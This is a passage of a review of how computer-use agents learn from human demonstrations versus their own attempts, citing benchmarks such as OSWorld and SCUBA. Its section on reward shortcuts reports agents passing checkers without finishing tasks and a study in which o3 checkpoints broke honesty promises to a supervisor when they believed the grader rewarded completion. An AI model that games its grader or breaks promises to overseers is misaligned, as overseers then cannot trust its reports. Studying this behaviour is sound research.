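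Liu and colleagues therefore used it only to find successes. The system stores each attempt that earns the reward and uses the stored attempts to train a second, much larger network, which reads both the page and the goal. The second network also makes its own attempts and learns from all of them, including the failures. Its successful attempts go into the same store.

This works even when successes are rare. In one email inbox task, the workflow policy alone succeeded 3% of the time, and the second network reached 99%. The limit is also temporary. A workflow restricts only the search for successes, so the finished network can still choose an action that no person demonstrated.

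### Ten demonstrations against a thousand

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, recorded ten demonstrations for each task. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same network by cloning the ten demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning. Workflow-guided exploration raised the success rate by an average of 42 percentage points across 11 tasks. On several of the hardest tasks, the comparison network did worse with as many as 1,000 demonstrations than workflow-guided exploration did with ten.

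The table shows the success rates for some of the 11 tasks.

| Task | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Workflow policy alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 named checkboxes | 0% | 43% | 84% |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Handle an email inbox | 43% | 3% | 99% |
| Tick up to six checkboxes after training on up to three | 64% | 17% | 64% |
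| Act on every matching social media post | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In the large-checkbox task, the cloned agent tended to press Submit before it had ticked all the boxes, a mistake the people in the recordings had not made. Submit was probably the easiest action to learn, because every recording contained a click on it, while the boxes differed from one recording to the next. The agent also sometimes got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. Liu and colleagues attribute both problems to overfitting to parts of the demonstrations. Workflow-guided exploration largely avoided them, because the second network never trains on the demonstrations themselves.

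The method failed completely when the agent had to act on every matching social media post. The workflow policy alone also scored 0% there, so it probably found too few successes for the second network to learn from. The main risk of a strict limit is that more practice does not help if the permitted actions rarely or never lead to success.

The hundredfold saving applies only to demonstrations. The agent still had to attempt each task many times, and a program had to check every attempt. The agent also chose from a list of page elements and could type only words that appeared in the goal, which ruled out half of the 80 tasks in the original benchmark. DeepMind's CC-Net later used far more demonstrations, but it controlled a mouse and keyboard and covered a wider range of tasks.

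### Showing a demonstration to a trained agent

Current agents start with broad training and often complete a task on the first attempt, so they rarely need a demonstration to find any reward. But they may not know the procedure a particular user wants. *UI-Mate*, published by a team at Tencent in August 2026, makes this its main argument for demonstrations. Instructions usually state the desired result but not the user's templates, file names or order of steps. An agent may fill these gaps differently each time, so it can succeed once and then fail on the same request.

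The demonstration enters as an additional input g to the policy:

π(a | o, i, h, g)

As before, o, i and h are the screen, the instruction and the history. The guidance g consists of the summary of subtasks described earlier and descriptions of the recorded actions for the current subtask. When the screen meets that subtask's completion test, the agent issues a special command and the guidance moves on to the next subtask. It never moves back, so if the agent wrongly declares a subtask complete, it loses the detailed steps for that subtask.

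One of the team's examples comes from Godot, a program for making video games. The demonstration has 323 actions, which the system divides into seven subtasks. In one, the agent writes code that makes the player's character fire bullets, then links that code to the file that defines a bullet. The subtask is complete when the code is in place and the settings panel shows the right file. The agent sees the 72 recorded actions of this subtask but only the titles of the other six. When the team supplied the whole demonstration at once, the model sometimes lost track of its progress and followed steps from later stages.

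The action descriptions identify each target by name and appearance rather than by coordinates, so the agent cannot simply replay them. If the screen doesn't match the demonstration, the agent should follow the screen, which the team says has "veto power".

### Training the agent not to copy blindly

Prompting alone does not reliably make a model behave this way. If every training demonstration matched the task, the model could learn to copy the next line without looking at the screen, and it would fail when the demonstration and the screen differed. The Tencent team therefore trained the model on a mix of demonstrations. Most fit the task, and the model should follow them. Some contain steps that do not fit the screen, which the model has to correct. Others are unrelated to the task, and the model has to ignore them.

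The team also removed minor actions, such as scrolling or closing a pop-up window, from the training demonstrations. The model still had to perform these actions, so it could not complete a task by copying alone. In use, the agent receives all the recorded actions for the current subtask. The team found that this extra detail helped once the model had learned to rely on the screen.

It is less clear how much the special training matters. Kimi K2.6, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not have it. Yet demonstrations raised Kimi's average score by 5.0 points, compared with 4.4 for Tencent's own model, on the one set of tasks for which *UI-Mate* gives results for both. A sufficiently capable model may be able to use a demonstration as a hint without special training.

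### Three tests with and without a demonstration

Tencent's larger model, UI-Mate-27B, completes 77.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified without a demonstration. To measure what a demonstration adds, the team ran the model on three sets of tasks with and without one, keeping the instruction, starting state, step limit and scoring the same.

The first set is 30 tasks from OSWorld-Verified. The second is 33 tasks from OSWorkerBench, a benchmark that the team built from 100 long office tasks in 41 applications, such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. A program checks up to 13 separate results in each OSWorkerBench task and awards partial credit. The third set, GameDev, has ten very long tasks, eight of them in Godot.

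| Test | Average score without | Average score with | Tasks better / same / worse | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (30 tasks) | 40.3% | 65.8% | 18 / 8 / 4 | 33 → 30 |
| OSWorkerBench (33 tasks) | 67.9% | 81.1% | 28 / 1 / 4 | 173 → 216 |
| GameDev (10 tasks) | 76.8% | 81.2% | 4 / 3 / 3 | 304 → 253 |

On the OSWorkerBench tasks, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. The GameDev result is much weaker. The team ran the set five times in each condition, and the lowest average with demonstrations, 76.2%, was below three of the five averages without them.

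A separate case, adapted from a newer version of OSWorld, shows how a demonstration can direct an agent's attention. The agent had to complete a visa-related form from several PDF documents and attach proof of $18,000 in funding. Without a demonstration, it enlarged a document but did not bring the relevant fields into view. It misread them, entered wrong values and attached a certificate for $12,000. The demonstration showed someone maximizing the viewer, scrolling to the important fields and comparing the figures. With the demonstration, the agent found the right certificate, and its score rose from 24.5% to 99.5%. The team chose this case to illustrate the method, so it does not measure the typical benefit.

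### Worse results and longer runs

Demonstrations made the agent more consistent, in both success and failure. Four of the OSWorld tasks went from failure in all five runs to success in all five. Another task, involving several applications, went from five successes to five failures. The team suggests that in such cases the agent misapplied the procedure or the procedure conflicted with the screen. Random variation is unlikely to explain this reversal. The demonstration seems to have led the agent to the same wrong result every time, even though training was supposed to give the screen precedence.

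With demonstrations, runs on OSWorkerBench became about 25% longer. The team attributes this to more complete work, because unguided agents often stop too early. In one task, the agent had to sort six emails and then update several programs for each promising customer. Without a demonstration, it handled one of the two best prospects, forgot the other and declared the task finished. With one, it handled both more completely. Steps rose from 107 to 166, and the score rose from 53% to 98%. In another task, though, the average run grew from 224 to 313 steps while the score fell from 53% to 18%.

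A hint can also change how an agent works. On the OSWorld tasks, the rank correlation between the length of the agent's runs and the length of the demonstrations rose from 0.66 to 0.86 once the agent could see them. The effect was clearer with Kimi K2.6, which often typed commands to avoid long sequences of clicks when it worked on GameDev without demonstrations. The demonstrations mostly used menus and windows, and with them its average run grew from 226 to 258 steps. Its average score rose too, perhaps because the longer route covered details that the commands had missed. But in a task that involved setting up the note-taking program Obsidian, the number of steps rose from 193 to 463, while the score rose by less than one point.

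### Who made the demonstrations

The OSWorld and OSWorkerBench results are weak evidence for human demonstrations. A stronger agent produced most of the demonstrations by completing the same tasks the weaker agent was later tested on. People then edited the recordings, for instance by removing detours and finishing incomplete parts. The weaker agent's gains therefore show that one agent can use another's edited solution to the same task. An office worker's recording of a similar job might help less.

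The gain would also be smaller on ordinary work, because the team chose OSWorld tasks that UI-Mate-27B had failed and a stronger agent could solve, which left plenty of room for improvement. A gain of 25 points on 30 tasks amounts to about two points across the whole benchmark of about 360 tasks, if nothing else changes. The selection was also imprecise. The model solved 6 of the 30 tasks in all five unguided runs, which suggests that some of the original failures were bad luck.

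*UI-Mate* gives two accounts of how the GameDev demonstrations were made. It first says that people recorded them and that the agent also received relevant online tutorials. It then describes a process for all three test sets in which an agent makes the first recording and people correct it. A column headed "Human Demo" doesn't settle which account is right, because the same heading is used for the lengths of the agent-made OSWorld demonstrations. The GameDev gain is therefore not clear evidence for human recordings, and some of it may be due to the tutorials, if the agent did receive them.

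OSWorkerBench includes 45 human-recorded demonstrations. Each shows a task related but not identical to the test task, which is closer to how an employee would teach an agent. The team has tried only ten of them. The demonstrations helped on balance after the team repeated the recorded segment to match the number of items in the new task, such as customers to process. Even then, the results were too unstable to include in the main findings. Adjusting the number of repetitions also gives the agent information it would normally have to work out itself.

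### Human recordings of altered tasks

*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with human recordings. For each of 361 OSWorld tasks, testers recorded a demonstration of a similar task with different details. For example, one original task was to copy all files with a certain ending while keeping the folder structure, and the tester demonstrated copying a single picture from one folder to another. The agent could reuse the general procedure but not the exact clicks.

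A model then converted the recording into written steps. Each step described what was visible, what the person probably intended, what they did and what should happen next. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, consulted these steps as "soft references" while planning its own actions. It completed 217 of the 361 tasks, or 60.1%.

This figure alone does not show how much the demonstrations helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct baseline, because the published scores of other agents come from runs without demonstrations and under different scoring rules. They did test their own system on 30 tasks without the human steps, and its success rate fell from 63.3% to 36.7%. That is a difference of 8 tasks, with one attempt at each of the 30, so chance may account for part of it. They had also designed their planner around a demonstration, so an agent designed to work without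 one might have done better than 36.7%.

The result is still evidence that human recordings can help when the task differs in its details from the recorded one. But GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a model that knows more about the software may gain less from the same recording.

### Written skills from browsing records

A developer can also compress recordings into general instructions before the agent sees them. *Work2Skill* (October 2026) presents WorkDemo-350, a dataset of human desktop demonstrations that an agent turns into reusable skills. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to web browsing in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*. A model reads the recordings and writes a card for each type of task, describing when the procedure applies, what to do, how to recognize completion and how to recover from common failures. For a sales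 report, the card might include instructions to set the date range, group the results by month and include only completed orders. Although the title refers to behaviour cloning, the method does not train the agent to predict recorded actions.

With these cards, the same agent's success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 tasks in copies of common types of website. The average number of actions fell from 31 to 23. On 152 tasks on live websites, the success rate rose from 32.9% to 68.4%.

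Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the agent should be free to override the instructions on its card. It completed 81.4% of the 258 tasks when it could override them and 77.5% when it always had to follow them, a difference of ten tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from the information on the card, not the freedom to ignore it.

The cards would probably help less with unfamiliar work than the overall gains suggest. The cards for the 258 tasks came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks. The model that wrote the cards for the live websites could also see the grading rules. The researchers removed specific answers, but a card could still point the agent to what the grader would check. The researchers also describe their sources as human browsing records in some places and agent runs in others.

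In a smaller experiment, two models wrote cards from identical recordings for 30 tasks. Cards by Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised success by 20 to 24 points, depending on which agent used them, whereas cards by Qwen 3.7 Plus made little difference. This suggests that the value of a recording depends heavily on the model that writes the cards, and some of the knowledge in a good card may come from that model's general training.

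### Video examples retrieved during a task

Recording a demonstration for every kind of task takes effort, so an agent might instead search for one when it needs it. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds relevant tutorials on YouTube, infers the presenter's actions and cuts each video into short segments, each with a stated purpose. Before each action, the agent chooses the segment that seems most useful or uses none.

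The system found suitable videos for 211 of 361 OSWorld tasks. On those tasks, the success rate rose from 46.8% to 50.3%, or about seven more tasks. Over the full set, it rose from 41.0% to 43.1%. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, it rose from 47.3% to 51.5%. For WebArena, the system used videos that other researchers had recorded to cover the skills involved.

These gains are much smaller than those from same-task demonstrations in *UI-Mate*. The agents and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but smaller gains are expected because a public tutorial seldom matches the task exactly and the inferred actions may contain errors.

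How the agent received the material also mattered. When it saw one whole video throughout the task, its success rate on the 211 OSWorld tasks was 45.8%, slightly lower than with no video. Written tutorials lowered the rate to 44.0%, and narration transcripts barely changed it. Removing the screenshots from the selected segments lowered the rate to 45.6%. Evidently, a long or loosely related example can distract an agent even when it contains the right information.

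The benefit depended on what the agent already knew. The success rate rose by 10.2 points on WebArena's tasks in GitLab, a program for managing software projects. It rose by only 0.4 points on tasks in a copy of the discussion site Reddit, where the agent could already write posts and comments without help.

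## The case for letting agents learn from their own attempts

The Reddit tasks suggest that a hint adds little when an agent already knows the software, so more capable agents may need fewer hints. Some researchers go further and argue that agents should learn mainly by trying tasks themselves. Such an agent needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, but no records of people doing the task.

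### Why imitation may set a ceiling

An agent that perfectly clones human demonstrations makes each choice as often as people did, even when a better option exists. Imitation can still produce an agent slightly better than the average demonstrator. For example, an agent that always takes the most common action avoids individual people's occasional mistakes. But cloning doesn't train it to look for a method that nobody recorded, or to prefer a rare method that works best.

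Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Human data also cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. An agent's own attempts do not run out, and they become more informative as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches situations that a weaker one never saw. Their example is AlphaProof, a program for proving mathematical theorems, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

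Silver and Sutton also distinguish two kinds of reward. The first comes from an expert who judges an action before seeing its consequences, for instance by rating a cake recipe that nobody has baked. The agent then gets no credit for an idea that is better than the expert realises. The second, which they call a grounded reward, measures what happened, such as whether people enjoyed the cake. Many grounded rewards are available in software, because a program can check a saved file or a database entry after the agent finishes.

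The argument that imitation limits an agent to human skill is strongest in fields such as mathematics, where people do not know the best method. Most office work consists of procedures that people know well, and an agent could be very useful without doing them better than people do. For such work, the case for learning from attempts depends more on saving human labor. People must record every new demonstration, whereas a computer can run and check attempts day and night.

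### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict the moves of strong players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it through games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It started with only the rules and played at random at first.

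At each turn, AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to search ahead, which usually produced a better move than the network alone would have chosen. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

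DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. In Go, an agent did not need human games to learn from, and accuracy in predicting human moves was a poor measure of skill.

Office software lacks several features that made this possible in Go. Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner. A program that plays against itself also has an opponent of its own strength, and one side wins every game, so even a beginner receives useful rewards. By contrast, an agent that clicks at random on a desktop will almost never complete a task. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this type did not move from simulations to open-ended problems. They expect language models, which start with broad knowledge, to make that move possible.

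### Training by comparing attempts

Many language-model agents learn from a comparison between several attempts at the same task. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Lv and colleagues apply it to computer use in four steps:

1. **Generate a task and a checker.** One model proposes a task and writes a program that inspects the result. A second model reviews both, and a third tries the task on a live virtual desktop. If the task is to change the style of all the text in a presentation, the checker opens the saved file and gives a reward only if every piece of text has the new style. Each accepted task costs about a dollar.
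2. **Run a group of attempts.** The agent tries each task eight times, with at most 50 turns per attempt. The attempts differ because the agent draws its actions at random from its policy.
3. **Compare the scores.** The training program calculates how far each attempt's reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. **Adjust the policy.** Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

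For attempt k with reward r_k, the comparison in the third step is

A_k = ( r_k − mean(r) ) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose that two of the eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success therefore has an A of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. A limit on the size of each update stops a few lucky attempts from changing the policy too much.

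The update resembles behavioural cloning, which raises log π(a | o, i, h) for every recorded action with equal weight. Group-scored training applies the same update to the agent's own actions but weights each by A, which can be negative. Because the agent practises on screens it reaches by itself, it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. This requires only the checker's result for the whole attempt, whereas DAgger requires an expert to supply the corrections.

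That verdict credits every action in a successful attempt equally, including pointless detours. Over many groups, a detour that makes no difference should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the credit and blame for it largely cancel out. This takes many attempts. Lv and colleagues train on 32 tasks at a time for up to 1,000 rounds, or up to 256,000 attempts, more than ten times the number of demonstrations in AgentNet.

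The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, because every A is then zero. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts have the same result is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is below 1% when p is 50%, but 43% when p is 10% or 90%, and 92% when p is 1%. Lv and colleagues therefore favour tasks that the agent completes about half the time, and they update their estimates of its success rate as it improves. The final success rate on OSWorld was 68.7% with this selection and 63.7% without it.

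### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported using this kind of training on a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without examples of good reasoning. It started from a pretrained model and gave rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the share of problems that the model solved on a single try rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps. DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of either, though it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

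R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. Neither problem lowered its reward as long as the answer was right. DeepSeek therefore trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning, which also made the early stages of training more stable. Models, including R1-Zero, wrote many of these examples, and human annotators cleaned them up. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly reduced accuracy. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, though it also went through further stages of training.

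An agent that operates a computer could develop a similar problem. If its reward depends only on the final file, it may produce the file in a way its user cannot follow or check. A few examples may be enough to prevent this, and people do not have to write all of them.

### Computer-use agents and their scores

In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each training stage contributed. They considered human recordings of complex tasks too expensive, so they had commercial models attempt about 8,000 tasks that had checkers for success. When no model could solve a task, they picked a model at random for each action, which sometimes combined the models' different strengths. They kept only the successful attempts, which contained more than 180,000 steps, and trained their agent to imitate them. The agent then practised on its own, with group-scored rewards.

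| Stage | Success rate on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-14B) | 15.2% |
| Cloning of model-made demonstrations | 31.9% |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Retraining on a sample of its own successes | 41.5% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

The first round of reinforcement learning stalled because the agent had begun to choose nearly the same actions every time. Lai and colleagues then retrained it on a selection of its successes from different points in training, when it had acted differently. This barely changed the success rate, but it made the agent's choices more varied, so a second round of reinforcement learning could improve it further. Imitating other models added about 17 percentage points, slightly more than the roughly 14 added by the later stages, in which the agent learned from its own attempts.

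The same researchers questioned whether an agent should work the way people do. They had a language model write commands for common operations in several programs, so an agent could call a command instead of clicking through menus. With these commands, GPT-4o completed 26.2% of OSWorld tasks without special training, compared with 11.2% when it could use only the screen. Recordings of office workers would contain few examples of such commands.

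ByteDance combined an agent's own practice with records of people working. Its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators who thought aloud while using their own computers. ByteDance had first tried to add the reasoning to recordings afterwards, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what people had been thinking. Other annotators watched the latest version of the agent work and accepted or replaced the actions it proposed, much as an expert does in DAgger.

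Reinforcement learning then raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld from 43.0% to 47.5%. On AndroidWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, the rate rose from 64.6% to 73.3%, even though most of the practice tasks for graphical interfaces were in a web browser. ByteDance trained a second network to predict the reward and compared each result with that prediction instead of using group scores, a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In its tests, PPO produced higher and steadier rewards than GRPO, so comparison within a group is convenient but not essential.

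The newer system by Lv and colleagues produced a larger gain, raising the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld from 41.8% to 68.7%. OpenCUA's largest model, which learned from human recordings and has eight times as many parameters, reached 45.0%. This is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because Qwen3.5-9B started close to where OpenCUA finished. The generated practice tasks also covered the same ten application areas as the test, so the gain might be smaller in unfamiliar software, although an audit found no copied instructions and very few near-duplicates.

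In July 2026, Lv and colleagues listed benchmark scores of 75.0% for GPT-5.4 and 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 72.4% for people. They call the benchmark OSWorld, but their scores for several older systems match those on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. The human score dates from the original 2024 version. In August, UI-Mate-27B reached 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the leading systems probably score higher now. These results show that agents can match people on such tasks, but not which training method is better, because the companies keep their training data secret.

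### When success is too rare to find

Trial and error can reinforce a success only after the agent has found one. If an agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, and almost all the computation is wasted. If demonstrations raise the success rate to 10%, 57% of groups contain both successes and failures. Many developers therefore begin by cloning demonstrations. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) did so for text-based household and science tasks because direct reinforcement learning needed too many attempts. Their agent outperformed earlier systems even before any reinforcement learning.

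Sometimes the agent never tries the action it needs, so it cannot earn a reward for it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, gave several models 18 tools for examining maps and other images. GPT-5 became more accurate, but the open Qwen3-VL models often became less accurate. In most of their errors, they either failed to call a necessary tool or drew a wrong conclusion from its output.

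Supporters of learning from attempts can reply that the first examples do not have to come from people. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to produce theirs, and Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*. In the DeepSeek demonstrations, the model first makes trial calls that show how each tool behaves, then turns to the user's request. Gao, Huang and colleagues used 1,500 requests for the demonstration stage and only 800 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

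On a benchmark of varied online tools, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 43.4% of the tasks without further training, 53.8% after imitating ordinary demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.1, and 66.4% with the full method. On a film database whose tools the model had not seen in training, imitation lowered the success rate from 69% to 65%, while the full method raised it to 86%. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the full method's advantage over imitation, since the full method also used the demonstrations with trial calls.

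Developers can also make the early tasks easier. When an agent fails a task, Lv and colleagues' system finds the first step that went wrong and divides the task into smaller ones, each with its own checker. It also combines tasks the agent has mastered into harder ones. Practice on these tasks raised the success rate on OSWorld from 64.6% to 68.7%.

An agent that only imitates demonstrations made by another model is unlikely to do much better than that model. The model may also have learned from recordings of people, so the new agent may still depend indirectly on those recordings.

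### Shortcuts that earn the reward

Training on outcomes reinforces whatever leads to the reward, including behaviour the developers did not intend. This risk depends largely on how accurately the automatic checker judges success. Experts reviewed 160 attempts for Lv and colleagues and agreed with the automatic verdict on 82.5% of them. But of the 18 OSWorld attempts the experts considered failures, the checkers passed nine. The sample is small, and some of the nine may have been near misses. Still, if an agent finds a reliable way to pass without completing the task, training will reinforce that behaviour as strongly as real success.

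ByteDance had no programs to check many of its web tasks, so the agent's own model judged each attempt from its text history and last five screenshots. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, the model fairly often marked failed attempts as successful, but staff who inspected the rewards found no substantial reward hacking. This finding is somewhat reassuring, provided the staff would have recognised reward hacking. ByteDance suggests that even failed attempts contain many correct steps that deserve reinforcement.

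A subtler problem is that an agent may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers intend. This stays hidden as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect it. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. The more the copies differ, each favouring what it was taught the grader rewards, the more the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise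 them as a test.

Researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
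|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often without documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion, so the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they said that honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations, which included harmless preferences such as the type of quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often, while the effect of preferences attributed to other parties changed little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

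The study shows that the tendency can grow during training on outcomes, even when nobody intends it. The results come from unfinished versions of one model, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. The study also covers coding rather than office software and does not compare reinforcement learning with imitation.

Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the tendency, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. More varied practice could strengthen it too. If 1,000 rewarded attempts all come from one program, training can reinforce a trick that works only there up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 programs, training can reinforce each local trick only about ten times, but it could still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards up to 1,000 times. Developers who vary practice tasks to prevent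 narrow shortcuts may therefore encourage this broader one.

Silver and Sutton reply that developers can correct a reward as problems appear. They propose combining measurements from the environment into a reward and adjusting it in response to users' satisfaction or concern. They concede that this does not guarantee good behaviour. Developers can also add a KL penalty, although Lv and colleagues give theirs a weight of only 0.0001.

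Revising the reward works best for shortcuts that someone notices. An agent that correctly predicts its grader's judgments gets the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training of the same kind therefore does not favor the second agent.

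## What human records add to a model that can already use software

The three views lead to different predictions about how human records affect an agent. If agents mainly lack examples of computer work, training on recorded actions should raise their success rates a lot. If demonstrations work best as hints, a few should help an agent that does not know the program or the procedure. If capable models can work out the steps themselves, human records should add little, and may even lead an agent to use a slower method than it would have chosen alone.

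Few comparisons isolate what human demonstrations contribute. In *UI-Mate*'s paired tests, for instance, a stronger agent made most of the demonstrations that produced the largest gains. A Salesforce benchmark comes closer because people made its demonstrations.

### Salesforce tasks with and without a demonstration

Companies use Salesforce's software to track customers, sales and support requests. New users usually need formal training, so a general model may not have learned its menus well. For *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) created 300 tasks in this software after interviewing people who use it in administration, sales and customer service. One task is to set up a sales territory with particular selection rules, which takes a person 31 steps across eight pages. A program checks the result of each task.

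The tasks come from 60 templates with five variants each. Trained annotators carried out the tasks, and GPT-5 condensed their recordings into short plans that name the menus to open and the fields to fill in. An agent given demonstrations received two plans from the same template. In some cases one plan described the exact task, and in others both described variants with different details.

Dai and colleagues tested nine agents. Browser agents received a list of page elements and a screenshot with numbered labels, while screen agents received only screenshots. The arrows show the change from working without demonstrations to working with them.

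| Agent | Success rate | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (browser) | 51% → 54% | 19.3 → 17.8 | $0.55 → $0.51 |
| o3 (browser) | 46% → 50% | 21.4 → 17.1 | $0.56 → $0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (browser) | 31% → 46% | 7.3 → 10.0 | $0.24 → $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (browser) | 35% → 46% | 11.3 → 11.2 | $1.16 → $1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (screen) | 27% → 48% | 8.0 → 7.3 | $1.44 → $1.34 |
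| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 (screen) | 39% → 40% | 25.1 → 24.6 | $1.17 → $1.19 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent (screen) | 16% → 29% | 5.8 → 5.3 | $0.59 → $0.52 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (screen) | 3% → 9% | 6.1 → 6.5 | not given |
| OpenCUA-7B (screen) | 1% → 5% | 20.5 → 18.9 | not given |

The agents in the middle of the range gained most. Both agents built on GPT-5 already did fairly well and improved by three points or less. The two small open models improved by only a few points because they could not use the plans effectively. The screen agents in general often clicked in the wrong place, and a plan to press "Add" does not help an agent that misses the button.

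The tests with and without demonstrations may not have covered exactly the same tasks. The success rates without demonstrations correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 300, but most of those with demonstrations correspond to whole numbers out of 260. Dai and colleagues also give relative changes for separate groups of tasks. If these changes compare the same tasks in both conditions, Claude's screen agent succeeded on about 31% of those tasks without demonstrations, rather than 27%. Its gain from demonstrations is still large, whereas GPT-5's gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

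Claude's screen agent succeeded 60% more often, in relative terms, when one of the plans described its task, and still 44% more often when it had only plans for similar tasks. This supports using demonstrations as hints, at least for models of that generation and software that takes training to learn.

Demonstrations could also replace a good route with a worse one. In one task that required opening the Reports page, the unaided agent clicked the Reports tab, which was already visible. With the demonstration, it opened the App Launcher menu, typed "Reports" into a search box and clicked the result. The annotator had taken the same detour, following an article on Salesforce's training site, and it remained in the GPT-5 summary given to the agent. A check for correctness would not have removed it, because it led to the right page.

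Gemini 2.5 Pro's average run grew from 15.6 to 19.5 steps with demonstrations. Dai and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that Gemini could find but the human plans lacked. Even so, demonstrations lowered the cost per completed task from about $0.77 to about $0.67 (cost per task divided by success rate).

### Human situations and human choices

A recording contains both the situations a person reached and the actions they chose there. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) describes a training method that partly separates the two. Two people recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in a single day, at about three minutes per task. Most recordings have 15 steps or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote plausible reasoning for each human action.

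In the next stage, Claude received the screenshot from each recorded step, the task and the person's earlier actions, and proposed nine alternative actions with reasons. Nobody carried out these alternatives. He, Jin and Liu simply added them to the training data, which grew to about 27,000 examples. The cloning objective for each recorded step therefore gains nine terms:

log π(a | o, i, h) + Σ log π(b | o, i, h)

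where a is the person's action and the sum runs over Claude's nine alternatives b. The screen o and the history h always come from the human recording. People therefore supplied all the situations but only a tenth of the actions.

The resulting agent, PC Agent-E, completed 36.0% of 141 Windows tasks, compared with 14.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model it started from. It also did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 32.6%. For comparison, He, Jin and Liu trained the same starting model on other data.

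| Training data | Source of situations | Source of actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings | People | People | 17.2% |
| 3,120 runs by Claude | Claude | Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings and 2,808 runs by Claude | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude | 26.9% |
| PC Agent-E | People | 10% people, 90% Claude | 36.0% |

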